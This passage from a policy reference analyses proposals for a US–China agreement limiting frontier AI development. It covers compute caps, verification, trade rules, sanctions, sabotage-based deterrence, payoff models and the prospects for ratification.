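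The network of institutes depends most on national regulators, because each would judge its own country's companies. Certification depends on them almost as much. An outside audit can show that a regulator is incompetent or corrupt, but it would struggle to detect a competent regulator that follows secret instructions. A central agency would need national officials mainly to provide access and enforce decisions. The MIRI draft relies on them least, since American and Chinese inspectors would be present at every monitored run, but it would still need cooperative local officials to find small clusters.

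A treaty between the two countries should therefore require a named national authority, enough trained staff, and access for foreign inspectors whom neither the company nor the local government can turn away. It shouldn't require independence, because one of the countries can't provide it.

### Drawing in countries that stay out

Even if the United States and China complied fully, a developer could move to a country outside the agreement. The proposals try to prevent this by controlling access to chips and markets.

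Belfield would back his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. The MIRI draft presumes that its members will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say members could stop that too. Trager and colleagues would also restrict imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if the goods' supply chains contain AI.

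The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for these trade rules. From 1990, its members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and they later banned exports to those countries and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive, and eventually every member of the United Nations ratified the treaty.

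Trade restrictions were only part of the reason the treaty succeeded. Chemical companies had developed substitutes, and developing countries received ten extra years to comply and money from a special fund. These effects are hard to separate, but Trager and colleagues cite a study that found treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

The protocol also shows where a trade ban becomes impractical. Its parties considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible, because customs officers couldn't tell which goods had been made with the chemicals. Goods made with AI raise the same problem on a larger scale. An inspector can find AI chips in a shipment, but can't tell whether an AI model helped to design a car. Restrictions on chips, cloud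 services and access to models would therefore work better than restrictions on all goods made with AI.

The Montreal Protocol lets its members trade normally with a non-member if they agree that it is obeying the rules. A similar provision would be useful for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but can't join most treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the AI agreement and admit inspectors without becoming a party. They base this on nuclear safeguards, which the IAEA applies in Taiwan through an arrangement with the United States.

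Benefits can also attract countries, but they carry risks. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology under its dual mandate, but the help states gave one another sometimes went further than they intended. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Similarly, a country given thousands of training chips for a public health project could move them to a weapons laboratory. Access to finished models and monitored cloud services is safer because the provider can withdraw it.

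Trade rules don't put much pressure on the two countries whose compliance matters most. The United States designs most of the chips, China is building its own supply chain, and a market without either would be small. Trade rules can bring third countries into an agreement between the two, but probably can't keep the United States and China in it.

### From consultation to sanctions

A company may miscount its compute, or a university may connect more chips than the rules allow. Most breaches won't be attempts to build a superintelligence, so the first response should be to ask questions and correct the mistake. If the council in MIRI's draft agreement finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". States are expected to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security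 Council before Protective Actions, unless there is no time.

The Montreal Protocol has dealt with breaches fairly gently. In 1995 Russia admitted it couldn't stop producing ozone-damaging chemicals on schedule. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped it get money to close the factories, which stopped production in 2000. This worked partly because a few more years of production did limited damage. The same approach would suit a government that had trouble registering small clusters, but not one that was halfway through training a forbidden model.

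Sanctions are slow too. A ban on chip sales would weaken a state only as its existing chips aged. A state with 100,000 hidden H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, so the threat of a ban has to deter the state from starting the run.

The threatened response to a breach must be hard to veto. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had an unusual "snapback" procedure, in which a complaint would restore UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief from sanctions but not their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed their validity. An AI treaty could make chip restrictions automatic in the same way after an unresolved finding, but governments could still refuse to enforce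 them.

A state could also avoid sanctions by leaving the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave that notice, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The state would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left.

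It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting this, since leaving would mean dismantling much of a national industry. A state that wanted to race ahead probably wouldn't obey anyway. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, chips that need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or moving key data centres to third countries. These would make withdrawal less dangerous, but countries would also be tempted to use the switches as weapons in unrelated disputes.

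### Sabotage and deterrence

As a last resort, the MIRI draft would allow any party to disrupt a project if there were "credible evidence" that it was an attempt to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits. The party could sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. It would have to act proportionately, limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

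The promise is least believable between the United States and China, where it matters most. If either bombed a data centre in the other, the victim would be a nuclear power that might not accept the attacker's evidence. The council would review the action afterwards, but the attacker would have a veto there too. Because the draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could in principle lead to an attack. Proportionality should rule that out, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether an attack was proportionate.

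The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Parties might consent in advance to measures against themselves, but their consent would not cover a country that never joined.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran by the United States and Israel in June 2025. The same two countries reportedly created Stuxnet. Such attacks can delay a programme, but they can also end inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the strikes. An attack on a data centre might achieve even less if someone had already copied the model elsewhere.

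Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat openly because they think it will deter states from cheating, and because written limits may prevent abuse. Their argument is reasonable, since powerful states may attack a project they fear whatever a treaty says. But an explicit right to attack would make the agreement much harder to sign and would give a hostile government an excuse to attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on a similar threat without a treaty. They expect a state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI to sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. If every great power knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argue that the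 great powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear and build large data centres away from cities.

Deterrence has the advantage that nobody has to ratify anything or trust an inspector. But a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a bid for dominance may look like ordinary commercial research. Suppose a government believes that a rival's project has a probability *p* of succeeding. Success would cost the government *L*, and sabotage, including the likely retaliation, would cost it *S*. If sabotage is sure to work, the government gains by attacking when

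*p* > *S* / *L*

If losing the race would be 20 times as bad for a state as the consequences of sabotage, it should attack once it thinks a rival's project has more than a 5% chance of succeeding. Higher stakes make the threat more credible, but they also reduce the evidence needed to trigger an attack, so a state could bomb a project that would probably have failed.

Inspections could lower *p* for harmless projects by showing what they were, and an agreed compute threshold would give both sides the same definition of a dangerous project. Deterrence therefore works better with some of the treaty's provisions in place. It also needs much of the same information as the treaty, because a government has to find a data centre before it can sabotage it.

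## Whether governments would agree

An agreement needs at least two governments that each prefer mutual restraint to a race. The two-state model at the start of this reference included the drawbacks of restraint and the harm from unrestrained development, but left out the reward a state might expect from getting far ahead, which largely determines whether a promise of restraint would last.

### When mutual restraint is stable

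Suppose a state that restrains itself loses 2, plus another 3 if its rival keeps racing, and each state that races inflicts an expected harm of 4 on both. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. In each cell, the first number is the outcome for state A and the second is for state B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | −2, −2 | −9, −4 |
| **A races** | −4, −9 | −8, −8 |

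If state B restrains its developers, state A loses 2 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A loses 9 by restraining its developers and 8 by racing. Each state does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable. A should choose restraint if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will.

Suppose A believes that racing would bring it a lasting lead worth *w*, which adds *w* to A's outcomes in the bottom row. If *w* is below 2, mutual restraint is still stable, though A needs more confidence that B will comply (more than two in three if *w* is 1). If *w* is between 2 and 6, A would still prefer both sides to stop, but it would gain by cheating if B complied. If *w* is above 6, A prefers the race to mutual restraint and has no reason to sign.

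Verification matters most in the middle range. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching A early enough for B to start racing too. A's expected outcome from cheating is then −4 + *w* − 4*q*, and cheating doesn't pay if

*q* > (*w* − 2) / 4

If *w* is 4, a detection chance above 50% is enough to deter A from cheating. If *w* is 5, the chance must be above 75%, or above about 38% if there is a penalty of 4 for getting caught. If *w* is 6, A loses nothing by cheating even when detection is certain, unless there is also a penalty.

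Inspections might change how much a government values a lead or how dangerous it thinks frontier AI is, but only indirectly. If a government learned that its rival was only weeks behind, a lasting lead would look less likely, but if the rival was two years behind, racing would look more attractive. Both governments can also expect to win, although at most one of them can be right.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

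President Trump has said publicly that the main thing in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese commentators were confident before the September summit, arguing that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

The two governments have nevertheless talked about AI for some time. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) calls this the first such statement by China. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's commerce ministry says the dialogue falls under the trade talks led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng,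 and that the two sides held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments published almost the same short text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. They said they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference between the two versions is that the White House's uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

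People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That precedent can support optimism or pessimism. The two powers signed a partial nuclear test ban within two months of the hotline agreement but took another nine years to limit their long-range missiles.

Bessent has been more specific than either leader. In September he said future talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and warned against illusions about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*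 (2026) reported. Exchanging test methods would help prepare for the audits in the conditional treaty, but it would not let either country test the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The broadcaster VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so its exact terms are unknown.

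On the same day, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management. A bilateral deal might not count as "globalist", but "anything to control" seems to cover a cap. Trump has accepted voluntary controls, as in the White House Accord he signed with six companies in September.

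China's government has criticised calls to slow AI development, though in less absolute terms than some headlines suggest. On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Amodei's essay had also called for tighter chip controls on China, so the government had reasons to object that were unrelated to safety.

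Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, gave a plainer rejection. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Because he is an adviser, his remarks are good evidence of the mood among Chinese experts but do not commit the government. Mint also reports that China's internet regulator has updated its safety framework, which warns that AI may develop beyond human control.

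As of December 2026, none of these statements contains a compute threshold, a cap or a duty to accept audits. Both governments want humans to stay in control, but neither has offered to limit its own developers in exchange for limits on the other's.

Export controls make such an exchange harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. A treaty with a chip registry would require China to let foreigners track its chips while the United States was limiting how many China could get. However, Washington could offer to relax the controls for declared data centres that accept inspections, although opponents would say that this strengthened a rival before anyone knew whether it would comply.

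### Proposals at the United Nations

Beijing says it wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance. In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, which could set rules and make AI a "public good", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). The United States has rejected regulation by international bodies, which is a particular difficulty for anyone who wants a central agency modelled on the IAEA.

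Other governments proposed several approaches at the General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye called for a UN convention, Germany wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting, Britain suggested global principles, and Austria proposed an agreement on autonomous weapons. Almost two-thirds of leaders mentioned AI in their speeches, according to an internal UN report cited by the newsletter Regroup Playbook.

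Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, offered a more detailed plan for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He acknowledged that countries don't trust one another and suggested starting with comparable test methods and reports of cross-border incidents. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

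The proposal with the most government support came from Finland and Norway, whose leaders launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission, and the number of supporters later passed 30. The declaration calls for compulsory tests before developers deploy models, and for independent evaluators with enough access. It also calls on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

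The Finland–Norway declaration is quite close to the conditional treaty, but it isn't binding and refers to capability thresholds rather than compute thresholds. The United States and China did not sign it.

The UN's own bodies can't impose limits either. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country discuss it. The panel could still influence an agreement by changing governments' estimates of the danger. According to Biometric Update, the panel called the July break-in at Hugging Face "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027.

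These dates are later than some campaigners hoped. In September 2025, more than 200 politicians and scientists asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but there is no sign that governments will do so.

A large majority of countries could negotiate a convention without the United States and China. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows the likely result. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it entered into force in 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Supporters believe it helps to stigmatise the weapons. It has not given inspectors access to any American or Russian missile base, and an AI convention adopted in the same way would not give them access to American or Chinese data centres.

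### What middle powers could do through their markets

Countries without leading AI companies can pressure those companies directly. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members should open their combined markets only to developers that accept pre-deployment tests and independent audits. They also want these countries to share testing facilities and agree on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

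A coalition of countries could make safety duties a condition of access to their markets without the US or China having to ratify anything. The EU already does this, and a larger coalition's market would be harder for a company to give up. But the threat of losing access would be enough to secure only some measures. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the coalition's countries. It would spend a few million dollars on audits to keep that income, but it would be much less willing to abandon a training run that it expected to earn $50 billion. Like the EU's law, the coalition's rules would not cover internal or military models.

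A boycott would also hurt the countries that imposed it, because many of their businesses rely on foreign models. Washington can cut off other countries' access too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models after a report that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

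Several middle powers have stronger leverage through the supply chain, since the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan make equipment or parts that AI chips depend on. So far, many have used it in partnership with the United States. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that nine countries joined the United States on 15 November in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. They included Japan, South Korea and Britain, as well as Australia and Singapore, whose leaders had signed the Finland–Norway declaration two months earlier. These countries could ask for safety conditions in return. But threatening to withhold parts from their main security partner would be very different from the policy they have just endorsed.

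### The objections

Most American opposition to a compute cap starts with the US lead over China. A cap would stop the leading country while letting the other continue up to the limit. If the largest American run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest Chinese run used 5 × 10^25, a cap of 10^26 would let China double its largest run and forbid the United States to repeat its own. The United States would still have more chips, but it couldn't use them for the largest training runs, where they were most valuable. If China then cheated without being caught, the United States might have given up its lead for nothing.

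This is a serious argument against a cap, but it has little force against Daley's proposal, which has none. It also depends on the American lead being secure. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and favours stronger regulation, thinks China may already be stealing the parameters of American models. If he is right, the United States is paying to develop models that China can copy.

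Inspections could also help spies, and the leading country has more secrets to lose. Until sealed reports and similar safeguards work, a government can reasonably refuse to let a rival examine its training methods. The risk of spying isn't a good reason to refuse a count of the chips in a declared data centre, which would reveal much less.

People who care about civil liberties worry that an authority that can locate every cluster of 16 chips, interview researchers and forbid some kinds of research could be turned against dissidents or political opponents, in a democracy as well as in China. Supporters can reply that uncontrolled development might concentrate even more power in a few companies or governments. They can also limit the authority's reach by monitoring only clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which would affect perhaps a thousand sites and leave universities and small businesses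 alone. The MIRI draft can't be narrowed in this way, because its low cap depends on finding small clusters and restricting research.

Delay would also harm people. If more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a treaty that postponed it for ten years would lead to ten million deaths that might have been prevented. A treaty that lowered the probability of human extinction by about 0.13 percentage points would save as many of the 8 billion people now alive, on average. Those who take the extinction risk seriously will think the delay is clearly worthwhile. Their opponents can answer that nobody can measure a change of 0.13 points, and that a halt might only postpone the risk. Much depends on whether researchers would use the extra time to learn how to control advanced models, because otherwise the treaty would cause deaths without preventing any.

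The charge that regulation protects today's leading companies is partly right. Audits alone shouldn't do much to exclude competitors, because a company that can afford a frontier training run can afford an audit. A cap would exclude them more. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using models trained before the halt, including many that exceeded the cap, but newcomers could never legally train equivalent ones.

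The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar problem between states. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire them, which is one reason India has never joined. A compute cap would need to compensate latecomers, for example by guaranteeing them access to the best existing models. Otherwise latecomers could fairly see the cap as a way for the leading countries to keep their lead.

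### Paying for verification before deciding

Some of these disputes don't need to be settled yet. In the summer of 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. In response, Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress wrote that they aren't sure the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the disadvantages, so they recommend preparations that would be worthwhile even if nobody ever slowed it.

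They set five tests for such policies. A policy should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should not slow the spread of existing AI. It should impose little burden or bring clear benefits if the feared risks never appear. It should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could misuse. Funding research on verification easily meets all five tests, but a cap would have difficulty meeting most of them.

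In case slowing down becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues want governments to define in advance the level of automated AI research that would be too risky. Companies that crossed that level would have incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to wider use of existing models.

Funding verification research early is like buying insurance. Even if there is only a one in ten chance that governments will want a treaty, the research is worth funding if a working system would then be worth more than ten times its cost. Developing and installing new hardware could take most of a decade, so a government that waited for a crisis would be much too late.

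Fist and colleagues' advice on China is harder to reconcile with a future agreement. They also recommend extending the American lead, to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. That may work, because China has more reason to bargain if it can't catch up. But a larger lead also raises *w* for the United States, which might become less willing to sign as it gains the power to demand good terms. The controls that preserve the lead are also among the Chinese government's main complaints.

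MIRI would object to any delay. The disagreement is over whether governments can safely postpone the commitment, and funding the research now is compatible with either view.

### The Senate and the routes around it

Under the US Constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats after the elections of November 2026. If every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would still need the votes of 11 Republicans.

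US Senate approval of such a treaty isn't impossible. Thirteen Republicans voted for the New START nuclear treaty in 2010, and 29 for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty by 98 votes to 0, but only in 1990, 16 years after Nixon signed it. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48.

President Trump is the bigger obstacle. Senators can't approve a treaty he hasn't submitted, and his term runs until January 2029. Congress can pass a domestic AI law over his veto with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, but it can't force him to negotiate with China. If he changed his mind, he would probably have a better chance than a Democratic president of winning Republican votes. China's ratification procedure probably won't cause much difficulty, because its legislature normally approves what the leadership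 has agreed.

Slow ratification is a particular problem for a treaty that sets compute thresholds. The United States took more than four years to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention after signing it, and better training methods could make a threshold obsolete in that time. The treaty would need a way to update its thresholds between signing and entry into force.

| Route | Approval in Washington | What it could contain | How it could end |
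|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Caps, audits and inspections | Formal withdrawal |
| US–China executive agreement | President, and Congress for some duties | Incident alerts, declarations, shared test methods | A new president's decision |
| Matching national laws | 60 Senate votes in practice, a House majority and the president, or a veto override | Audits and reporting at home | Repeal by either country |
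| The MIRI draft's sequence | As for a full treaty, plus laws on research | An immediate cap, with registration of chips in stages | Withdrawal after 12 months' notice |

An executive agreement would be the fastest route. The president could agree to share incident reports without Senate approval. He could probably also require companies to declare large training runs, since Biden's 2023 order did so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. Foreign inspections would be harder. To implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a separate law in 1998 that set out how inspectors could enter private plants, with a warrant if the owner refused.

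Under a 1961 law, the US president needs a treaty or authorisation from Congress before committing the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody has settled whether a frontier model counts as an armament. A president can also easily abandon an agreement that a predecessor made alone. President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, less than three years after President Obama's government negotiated it.

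Instead of making a formal promise to each other, the two rival countries could each pass a law with the same threshold and audit rules, perhaps with a clause delaying the rules until the other's law takes effect. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally, according to Fist and colleagues. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to stop opponents from delaying it with a filibuster, but expects a veto override to be hard unless Congress weakens the rules. Matching laws would leave each government to take the other's word about enforcement, so they would do little about a secret military training run.

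The MIRI draft begins with the United States and China and lets other countries join later. Governments would register chip clusters in stages, largest first. This order is sensible for inspections but politically difficult, because the ban on large training runs would come at the start. Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. Starting with declarations and adding a cap only after both sides had tested their inspections would require less trust at first. However, it would leave frontier training legal during the years that MIRI considers most dangerous.

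Another serious accident could change these calculations faster than diplomacy would. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who left with a warning about extinction, did the most to build support in Congress. He expects that winning over Trump or a veto-proof majority would take something at least as shocking.

If an accident raised each state's estimate of *h*, the harm from one racing state, from 4 to 6 in the payoff table, mutual restraint would be stable as long as *w*, the value of the lead, was below 4 instead of 2. A state would prefer an all-out race only if *w* was above 10, up from 6. But the same accident could also raise *w* by convincing a government that the technology was more powerful than it had thought. After Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union was already working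 on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.
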